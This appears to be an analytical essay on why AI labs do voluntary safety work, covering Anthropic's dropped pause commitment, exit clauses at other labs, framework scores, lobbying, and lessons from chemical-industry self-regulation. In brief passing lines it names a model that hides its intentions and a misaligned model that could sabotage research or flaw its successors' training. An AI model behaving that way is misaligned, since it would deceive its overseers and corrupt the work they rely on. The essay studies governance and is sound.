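Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but wrote in a personal capacity, at first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, then became more positive. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy it without the added transparency. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought keeping the promise and then using the exception would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk it was adding, so they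 preferred an open change. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

The timing supports the view that Anthropic gave up a commitment that was becoming burdensome. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said this was getting harder to rule out. If a model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

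Option reasoning can explain why a promise to pause is attractive at first but not later. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would have cost $1 billion in 2023 and had a 5% chance of becoming necessary within two years. The expected cost is $50 million, so a promise that brings $500 million in trust and easier recruitment is worth making. If a pause in 2026 would cost $20 billion and the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $10 billion, and the same promise is worth abandoning. Karnofsky's account of bad incentives could also explain this decision.

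Anthropic's additions also fit the hedge hypothesis. Williams and Freund note that its new risk reports contain broadly the same information that companies are expected to give regulators under SB 53 and the EU code. Anthropic therefore expanded work that helps it comply with current rules, while withdrawing a promise that went well beyond SB 53. This evidence is only suggestive, because a lab that only wanted to be more open would also publish risk reports.

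### Exit clauses at other labs

OpenAI added its own exit clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

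OpenAI's exception was easier to check than Anthropic's in version 2 because it depends on a rival's release, which is public, whereas only a rival's own staff may know that it is about to pass a danger threshold. OpenAI still decides for itself which safeguards are comparable and which increases in risk are meaningful.

Google DeepMind made its stronger measures conditional a year before Anthropic did. Its February 2025 framework described some of them as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether other organizations adopted them too. Anthropic's change in 2026 therefore brought it closer to Google DeepMind's position. The change attracted more criticism, probably because Anthropic had promised more.

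In its February 2025 framework, Meta defined its danger threshold partly by comparison with competitors' models. It promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk sufficiently. If a competitor's model already offers the same help, Meta can argue that its own does not uniquely enable the attack. Meta would not need to invoke an exception, so outsiders might never learn that a competitor's release had affected its decision.

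All these clauses let a lab consider how much risk it adds to what others have already created. Suppose each model without safeguards gives a terrorist an independent 10% chance of getting the help needed for an attack. The first model creates a 10% risk, and the next four add about 9, 8, 7 and 7 percentage points. Each lab can say that it adds less risk than the one before, but the five models together raise the risk to 41%.

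### What twelve companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, and gave more credit for a firm commitment than for a statement that the company "may consider" a step.

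Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more using existing practices. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company removed the pause commitment.

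Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. But all 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audits. Without a defined limit, a company can follow a clear procedure and still accept more risk each year.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without those limits. It also released Grok 4 without reporting the model's test results, although it had committed to sharing them. xAI avoided having to explain why it had released a model that exceeded its draft limits, but the sequence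 doesn't prove that it removed the limits because of Grok 4's results.

The scores measure what companies promise, so a careless lab with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI, which conducted the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

### What makes leaving expensive

Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would legally count as a violation is unclear. A developer can change its framework if it explains why, so the law makes it harder to ignore a promise secretly than to withdraw it openly. The duty to follow a framework doesn't cover Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy.

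The EU code comes closer to Anthropic's old pause commitment. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can challenge their reasoning.

Breaking a promise can also be costly under consumer protection law. OpenAI may face such costs, because states have cited its unfulfilled pledge of computing power. This gives labs a reason to announce that they are withdrawing a promise before they break it, as Anthropic did.

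OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors have to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Courts also give directors wide discretion. The status therefore mainly protects directors who choose safety over profit, and does little to make other directors do the same.

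Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, designed to eventually choose a majority of its board. Under the current policy, the board and the trust must both approve a risk report if the argument that competitors are just as dangerous plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This gives the trust a veto when Anthropic would be most tempted to lower its standards. But the board can amend the policy after only consulting the trust, so the veto is secure only while the directors want to keep it. Voting control by a company's founders has a similar weakness, because founders who can protect an expensive promise from other shareholders can also abandon it themselves.

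OpenAI accepted stronger outside enforcement in October 2025, when it needed the approval of California's attorney general to restructure. It agreed to keep its nonprofit in control of the business and to have directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's framework would allow it.

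| Constraint | Who can enforce it | How the lab can still loosen its promises |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Publish a weaker framework and explain why |
| EU code of practice | European Commission | Set looser criteria for acceptable risk, if the Commission accepts them |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Argue that the directors balanced the competing interests |
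| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, through board appointments and some approvals | Have the board amend the policy after consulting them |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement | California's attorney general | Persuade the safety committee, or renegotiate with the attorney general |

OpenAI's agreement is probably the hardest of these to escape, because someone outside the company enforces it and OpenAI cannot change the terms alone. The attorney general's November 2026 lawsuit also shows the office is willing to take OpenAI to court over safety. The agreement protects the committee's authority to stop a release, but does not specify when it must use that authority.

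Labs could also make promises that are cheaper to keep and easier to check. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Anthropic has already estimated, in version 2.1, that ASL-3 security would require 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. If it made that estimate a published minimum and reported the figure each year, outsiders could check whether it had met the minimum without knowing anything about its competitors.

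## Other motives for safety spending and how to tell them apart

Long before AI labs existed, economists asked why companies do more than the law requires. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* said that a sudden surge of voluntary environmental work by American companies seemed "strange, if not downright suspicious." One innocent explanation was that pollution is often a sign of wasteful production, so cleaning up also saves money.

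AI labs have at least six possible motives for safety work besides hedging against future regulation, and a lab may act on several of them at once.

### Belief in the danger

The people who run the labs may think that AI is dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believed even the lower figure would want to spend heavily on safety whether or not regulation was likely. This belief also explains some safety work better than hedging does, such as research on controlling future models, which current laws barely reward.

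A lab's beliefs about safety can also lead it to be less cautious. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. In it, the company calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" on keeping safety-focused labs at the frontier. A lab that reasons this way could shorten a safety test to keep up with a rival and still be acting on its beliefs. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government.

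A motive that can justify both slowing down and speeding up is hard to test. The best evidence for it would be safety spending that changes with the models' capabilities, regardless of how bills to regulate AI are progressing.

### Customers and recruits

A bank that lets an AI agent handle its records wants the agent to be reliable and the records to stay private. These goals can conflict, because a lab has to look at how people use its models to catch misuse. Anthropic's 30-day data retention, introduced to help investigate jailbreaks, put off some customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this policy among several reasons the company's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

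In September Anthropic announced a replacement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The new system still detects misuse but stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, health care and law. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention. Commercial pressure therefore led Anthropic to spend more on a safeguard and to suspend part of the old one for a few months, and both decisions can be explained without a change in the law.

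Safety work can also help a lab hire. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 researchers would each want another $500,000 a year to work at a lab they considered reckless. A good reputation would then save the lab $100 million a year, half the cost of the testing team in the earlier example. A lab with this motive would favor work that researchers admire, such as published alignment research, over filters and compliance reports. The motive would also grow stronger when rivals speed up, since they compete for the same researchers.

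### Acting first to prevent a law

A company may restrain itself so that nobody bothers to pass a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this strategy for companies that pollute. The companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and they cannot reverse that choice later. The public then decides whether to organize and lobby for a stricter standard, which takes time and money. If they do, the companies lobby against them and the government sets a standard between what the two sides want. Finally, the companies make and sell their products.

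To apply the same reasoning to AI with invented figures, suppose a campaign would cost the public $40 million and win a law requiring ten units of safety, each worth $10 million to the public. If the labs provide nothing, the campaign brings a net gain of $60 million, so it goes ahead. If they have already provided six units, the law would add only four, worth $40 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The campaign is then not worth starting, and the labs avoid the law by providing six units instead of ten.

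This works only if campaigning is neither too hard nor too easy. If a campaign cost more than $100 million, the public would never start one and the labs would have no reason to provide anything. If it cost $5 million, the labs would have to provide nine and a half units to prevent it. Preventing it would then save them so little that they might prefer to let the campaign go ahead and fight over the law's terms.

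The public doesn't necessarily lose from this. In the example, it gains $60 million either way. Maxwell and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, the public does better when companies act first. Voluntary cuts raise the total that a campaign would eventually win, so companies have to offer more to prevent one.

Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40%, even though no regulation limited these chemicals. The researchers used the share of each state's residents who belonged to conservation groups as a measure of the regulatory threat, and they allowed for the possibility that pollution itself makes people join. States with higher membership had lower releases.

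Conservationists are also a company's neighbors, employees and customers, so the result may partly reflect pressure unrelated to new laws. Companies also had to disclose their releases from 1987 on, and some may have reduced them out of embarrassment. Maxwell and colleagues treat disclosure as one reason the threat of regulation grew, but the two effects are hard to separate in their data.

AI labs do not fit this model very well. Their voluntary frameworks gave legislators in California and New York something to copy, which probably made laws easier to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic also both endorsed Illinois's audit law, which a company trying to prevent legislation would be unlikely to do. More plausibly, labs accept mild rules in the hope of avoiding strict ones.

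A lab that spends on safety to prevent a law would cut that spending if the threat of regulation disappeared, and so would a lab that spends as a hedge. Once a law becomes certain, however, the hedging lab spends more because its preparations are about to become useful, while the lab that was trying to prevent the law no longer has a reason to do more than the law requires.

### Rules that cost rivals more

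A lab that already tests its models may want a law that makes its rivals do the same. Suppose a testing rule costs a prepared lab $50 million, while an unprepared rival has to delay a product and loses $500 million in sales. If a fifth of those sales go to the prepared lab, it earns $100 million and comes out $50 million ahead. Its safety team is then a bet on regulation rather than a hedge, because the lab makes more money if the rule passes than if it doesn't.

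Lansing suspects Anthropic of something similar, noting that the company publicly opposed California's SB 1047 but endorsed the far weaker SB 53. Lansing concludes that Anthropic wants to keep control over AI regulation. But after lawmakers amended SB 1047 in August 2024, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 would also do little to hurt Anthropic's rivals, since large companies can easily afford to comply with it.

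### Safety for appearance

Symbolic adoption means adopting a policy or an office for appearance while daily practice stays the same. The classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), argues that organizations take on departments, policies and procedures because society expects them of a properly run organization, whether or not they improve the work. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources. If the new structure gets in the way of efficient work, the organization keeps it but lets the work go on as before. It also avoids inspecting too closely, since an inspection would reveal the gap between policy and practice.

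Meyer and Rowan also observed that adopting accepted techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence." Appearing responsible can therefore save a company money in court, though this protection may fail if a plaintiff's lawyers obtain internal records that contradict the appearance.

A later review, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, describes how such practices become more entrenched as more organizations conform to them, which makes the organizations more alike. The spread of safety frameworks looks like this, since many labs modeled theirs on Anthropic's. But a lab that copied the framework because it was sensible would look the same from outside. A lab's failure to follow its own framework is better evidence of symbolic adoption. For example, xAI released a model that exceeded the limits in its draft framework.

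The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) makes a broader accusation. Shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November, the nonprofit signed a statement contrasting the company's safety branding with its "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. The charge is serious, but it concerns Anthropic's strategy more than its safety teams, since a company can do real safety work on a system that it would be wiser not to build.

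### What each motive predicts

For each motive, the table shows what a lab would do if that were its only motive. These predictions come from the arguments above, not from observed behavior. An asterisk marks those that help distinguish hedging against regulation from the other motives.

| Motive | The regulatory threat falls for years | Rivals speed up | Customers stop caring | A strict law becomes certain |
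|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Closes work that is mainly useful for compliance* | Keeps the work only if the expected saving exceeds the higher cost | Changes little | Expands its existing team before the deadline* |
| Belief in the danger | Changes little | Slows down or speeds up, depending on which it thinks is safer | Changes little | Changes little if it already does more than the law requires |
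| Customers | Changes little | Keeps what buyers notice and trims what delays releases | Cuts | Starts late and builds what the law requires |
| Recruitment | Changes little | Spends more on research that attracts staff | Changes little | Changes little |
| Forestalling a law | Cuts | Finds restraint harder unless rivals join in | Changes little | Stops doing more than the law requires |
| Burdening rivals | Cuts, and campaigns less | Campaigns harder for rules | Changes little | Expands, and presses for strict enforcement |
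| Appearance | Keeps the documents but neglects them | Keeps the documents and cuts the work behind them | Makes fewer public claims | Writes new documents but adds few tests |

If a lab cuts safety spending after the threat of regulation has been falling for a long time, that counts against belief in safety, attracting customers or recruiting staff as its main motive. If it expands safety work early, once a law becomes certain, that counts against trying to prevent the law or simply look responsible. A lab that did both might still be trying to burden its rivals, but then it would campaign for the law, whereas a lab that was only hedging would prefer that the law never came.

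These tests need independent information about the threat of regulation, because a lab can always claim that it saw a threat others missed, or saw none where others did. They also work better on single activities than on whole labs, since a lab may build a misuse filter because customers want one but keep its alignment team because researchers would otherwise resign.

### What Anthropic told investors

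Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on October 26, 2026, and should be read with some caution because such filings list every conceivable risk. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that companies, especially government contractors, often warn that regulatory changes could hurt them. Anthropic's warnings show what it thinks could happen, but not how likely it thinks those outcomes are or how much it spends to prevent them.

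On the cover of its SEC filing, Anthropic presents safety as part of its identity, describing its status as a public benefit corporation as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility." In the risk factors, it says that any safety controversy, real or perceived and regardless of fault, could significantly damage its business. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company also concedes that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them. These passages are at least as consistent with protecting its reputation among customers as with preparing for regulators.

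Anthropic also gives a reason for safety work unrelated to customers or the law. Nolan quotes the company's warning that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. A lab that depends this heavily on its own models needs them to be reliable, so it would want alignment research even if it had no moral concerns and expected no new laws. This weakens the earlier assumption that long-term alignment work has no users, since Anthropic is becoming one itself.

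Anthropic says that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which makes preventing one more valuable to Anthropic than it would be if the company could buy coverage.

Anthropic's prospectus has not made clear how much the company spends on safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, but not the share that goes to safety. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing include several large sums but no safety budget. Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. The hypothetical testing team, at $200 million a year, would cost about 0.15% of that cash. A lab with that much money could easily pay its safety staff, but the computing power they use and the releases they delay are more expensive.

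Mowshowitz found the filing discouraging on that point, though an investor might find the same passages reassuring. In his reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company. It will not slow frontier development on its own, only as part of an industry-wide effort, which matches the 2026 version of its scaling policy.

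Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. This is a fair criticism of what the law requires, but the omission is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy the shares.

Anthropic's statements about regulation are harder to explain with the hedge hypothesis. Lansing reproduces a passage in which the company says it has advocated rules that could "increase our compliance burdens" or "slow our growth relative to competitors," and will probably continue to do so. A lab that saw regulation only as a danger to prepare for would not spend money to bring it closer, but a lab that believed in the rules, or expected them to hurt its rivals more, would. Anthropic warns here that the rules could hurt it more than its rivals,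 but a company selling shares has strong reason to mention the bad outcome and leave the favorable one unstated.

### When a safety reputation attracts the government

The hedge hypothesis assumes that safety work makes government action less damaging to a lab, but Anthropic told investors that its public stance could make such action more likely. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company listed as possible actions investigations, enforcement that similar rivals might not face, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff.

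The earlier formula can include this cost. Suppose that L × S, the expected yearly saving from being ready, is $400 million and the team costs $200 million a year. If the lab's reputation for safety adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of a government action costing $5 billion, that adds an expected cost of $250 million a year. Hedging then loses the lab an expected $50 million a year.

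A lab could avoid most of that backlash by preparing for regulation quietly. The backlash Anthropic describes comes mainly from its executives' statements and the policies it supports, so a lab that was only hedging against regulation would keep its safety testers and drop the advocacy. Anthropic instead told investors that it expects to continue speaking out, which is some of the best evidence that it has other motives.

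Labs cannot always prepare quietly, though, because SB 53 and the EU's code require them to document their risks. Anthropic says in the filing that regulators have already used its disclosures "as the basis for heightened scrutiny" and could impose stricter requirements on it than on less transparent competitors. If that is right, thorough testing exposes a lab to more scrutiny and stricter rules whenever it has to publish the results.

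The company's dispute with the Pentagon is the most serious case. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, then designated the company a "supply-chain risk."

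Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that, however the litigation ends, the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, buy from someone else or demand extra protection in their contracts.

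The district court's finding of retaliation supports the view that Anthropic's public positions increased its exposure. But the immediate cause of the dispute was Anthropic's refusal to accept a customer's terms, and the government might have punished any important supplier that did the same. Anthropic's safety tests played no part in the dispute. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic believed in the principle it was defending, since it put its federal business at risk when no law required it to.

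*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) places the dispute in a six-month series of clashes that ended with the June export controls. A safety reputation at most partly explains those controls, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release that month. Anthropic's relations with the White House have not been uniformly bad. Lansing notes that Amodei attended Trump's meeting of AI executives in September and had a private dinner with the president beforehand.

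Stanciuc lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of the export controls among the open disputes in the filing. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had reported some of the same concerns in early October. A testing team can do something about the export controls, but very little about a president who dislikes the company. To the extent that labs fear government action motivated by such dislike, they would do better to invest in political relationships.

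### Political spending as another hedge

A lab can lobby against a rule as well as prepare for it, and successful lobbying makes preparation less valuable. Suppose a lab would lose $2 billion if a strict rule found it unprepared, and $20 million a year in political spending cuts the yearly chance of that rule from 20% to 15%. The political spending saves an expected $100 million, or $5 for every dollar. At the original 20% chance, the testing team saves an expected $400 million for $200 million, or $2 for every dollar. If further lobbying cut the chance to 9%, the team's expected saving would fall to $180 million, less than its cost, and the lab would close it.

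Direct lobbying is cheap compared with safety teams. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Even OpenAI's figure is less than 1% of what the hypothetical testing team would cost.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes strict state AI laws and raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

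| | Side opposed to strict state laws | Side in favor of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
| Connection to a lab | OpenAI's president is a donor | Anthropic itself is a donor |
| Early sum | $125 million raised in 2025 | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 |

The roughly six-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference between the two labs. Brockman gave as an individual, and much of the $125 million came from investors with interests in many AI companies. The other side's figure covers a single donor, and both sums predate most of the midterm campaign.

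Whether a lab spends money to support or oppose regulation is better evidence of its motives than how much it spends. A lab that spends to make strict rules less likely reduces the risk that a hedge would cover, so it has less need to prepare for them. Anthropic paid to make rules more likely, which increases that risk. This fits a belief that safety matters or a wish to burden rivals, but not a pure hedge. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it keeps a large testing staff while its president helps fund opposition to state laws. Both make sense if the testers are there to meet European rules, satisfy customers or inform the company's own release decisions.

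### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has also tried to write regulation itself. On October 16, 2026, Politico published an AI safety bill that the company had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model if there was an imminent risk of it killing more than 50 people. That threshold is less unusual than it looks, because SB 53 already defines a catastrophic risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Lansing, however, regards the bill's threshold as damning.

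The critics' stronger objections concern how hard the power would be to use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show a court that the catastrophe was imminent, and model evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

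A requirement to prove imminent danger would rarely stop a release in time. The risks that worry Anthropic most, such as a model that hides its intentions, may be impossible to demonstrate in advance. Unlicensed evaluators could also make it easier for a lab to pass with a superficial test. A lab that supported regulation only out of concern about the danger would probably ask for more than this, unless it had concluded that no stronger law could be enacted.

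The bill makes more commercial sense. Anthropic already does most of what a moderate federal law would demand, and a single law would spare it from following several state ones. It also had a particular reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had taken two of its models off the market in June without a judge's involvement. If such a law became the government's main route for blocking a model, sudden and unexplained interventions would become less likely, and Anthropic would have less need for its safeguard engineers as protection against them.

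## Does safety effort rise and fall with the threat of regulation?

Researchers have measured whether companies in other industries that volunteered to behave better did so. Two studies of American industrial companies are especially relevant to AI labs. One covers a program of promises that nobody enforced, and the other examines how inspections and threats affected whether companies kept their promises.

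### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that all its members had to adopt.

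The program listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets, much as AI safety frameworks let labs choose their own danger thresholds. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. The association never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements in the program's first decade, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish one another.

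King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the Responsible Care program with data on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Factories had to report their toxic releases to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and products. Of the companies in the data, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

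Responsible Care members improved more slowly than other companies, by about a ninth of a standard deviation per year. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After the program began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among nonmembers and about 2 points among members. At the factory level, the increases were 13 points for nonmembers and 6 for members. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Maxwell and colleagues found lower toxic releases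 in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Outside pressure may therefore have changed companies' behavior even though the formal program added little.

Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that polluted heavily for their size and products. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as informal insurance, since after an accident a company could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Membership would then be a cheap hedge against lawsuits, and it did not require the company to pollute less. A lab could use a published safety framework in the same way.

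The members' slower progress has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than nonmembers, or they may already have made the easiest improvements. The analysis also left most of the variation in companies' progress unexplained.

The nuclear power industry's program seems to have worked better. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry. There are also few AI labs, but they compete intensely, and until 2026 no American regulator could punish a lab for ignoring its own safety framework.

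A chemical industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that the industry had replaced its old codes and introduced a security program with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes King's later work, which concludes that effective programs rely on activist groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often use third parties to check compliance. Illinois's audit law could give AI labs this kind of third-party check, depending on how demanding the auditors are.

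### Inspections and explicit threats

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities could commit to find, report and correct their own violations, and the Environmental Protection Agency would usually reduce their penalties in return. Short and Toffel studied which facilities then improved their compliance and which had committed only for appearance.

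Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's own sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement.

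The result for inspections fits the hedge hypothesis, because a company that expects an inspection has more to gain from being ready. The result for explicit threats fits less well. If companies responded only to expected penalties, a direct threat should have produced more effort. A company that makes a promise to escape punishment may do just enough to satisfy the regulator at that moment.

Anthropic made commitments of this kind to the government in June 2026, while export controls kept its models off the market. If labs behave like the facilities in this study, continued checks by officials will make Anthropic more likely to keep its commitments. The study also suggests that European rules will change labs' behavior more than SB 53 does, because the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, whereas California relies mainly on what developers report. But a factory's air permit specifies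 what it may emit, while officials who inspect a lab have no agreed standard for a good test of dangerous capabilities.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, share information on risks, protect unreleased model weights and publish reports on what their models could do. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

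In August 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. A company received a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them, but Meta also scored zero. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing safety information. Membership probably raised their scores directly, since two of the 30 indicators concern such a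 forum.

These scores measure disclosure more than practice. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have protected its weights well and still scored zero. Security teams also have good reason to keep their defenses secret.

The method can also miss broken promises, because Wang and colleagues did not use leaks or press reports. OpenAI scored 83% for a period when, according to Fortune, it had denied its Superalignment team the computing power it had pledged. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework only 33%. The two scores are compatible, because a company can publish evidence of meeting most of its vague commitments and still fall far short of good practice. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments, and some companies already had safety teams.

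In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. On paper this was the most demanding promise labs had made as a group, but each lab chose its own thresholds and no one could enforce them.

Several labs met the deadline even though President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. Within weeks of the revocation, Google DeepMind updated its framework, Meta published its first and xAI released a draft. This is only weak evidence against the hedge hypothesis. A lab that cared only about American federal regulation could have stopped, but a framework takes little effort to write, breaking a promise just before an international summit would have been embarrassing, and the EU's rules for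 general-purpose models were due to start applying that August.

### Three periods compared

If labs were hedging, we would expect them to have added safety work as the threat of regulation grew in 2023 and 2024, held back when the federal government retreated from regulation in 2025, and added more under state pressure in 2026. The table groups the main changes by period.

| Period | Regulatory threat | What labs added | What they kept | What they dropped or loosened |
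|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Grew, until the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 | The White House and Seoul commitments, the first safety frameworks, and OpenAI's Superalignment and Preparedness teams | Dangerous-capability tests | Superalignment and AGI Readiness at OpenAI |
| 2025 | Fell at the federal level but grew in Europe and some states | Frameworks at Meta and xAI, stricter safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI | Tests, system cards and the Preparedness team | Some limits and deadlines in published frameworks |
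| 2026 | Grew in the states and, from June, at the federal level | Documents for state laws, and broader monitoring of training at OpenAI | System cards and outside testing | Anthropic's commitment to pause, and OpenAI's Mission Alignment team |

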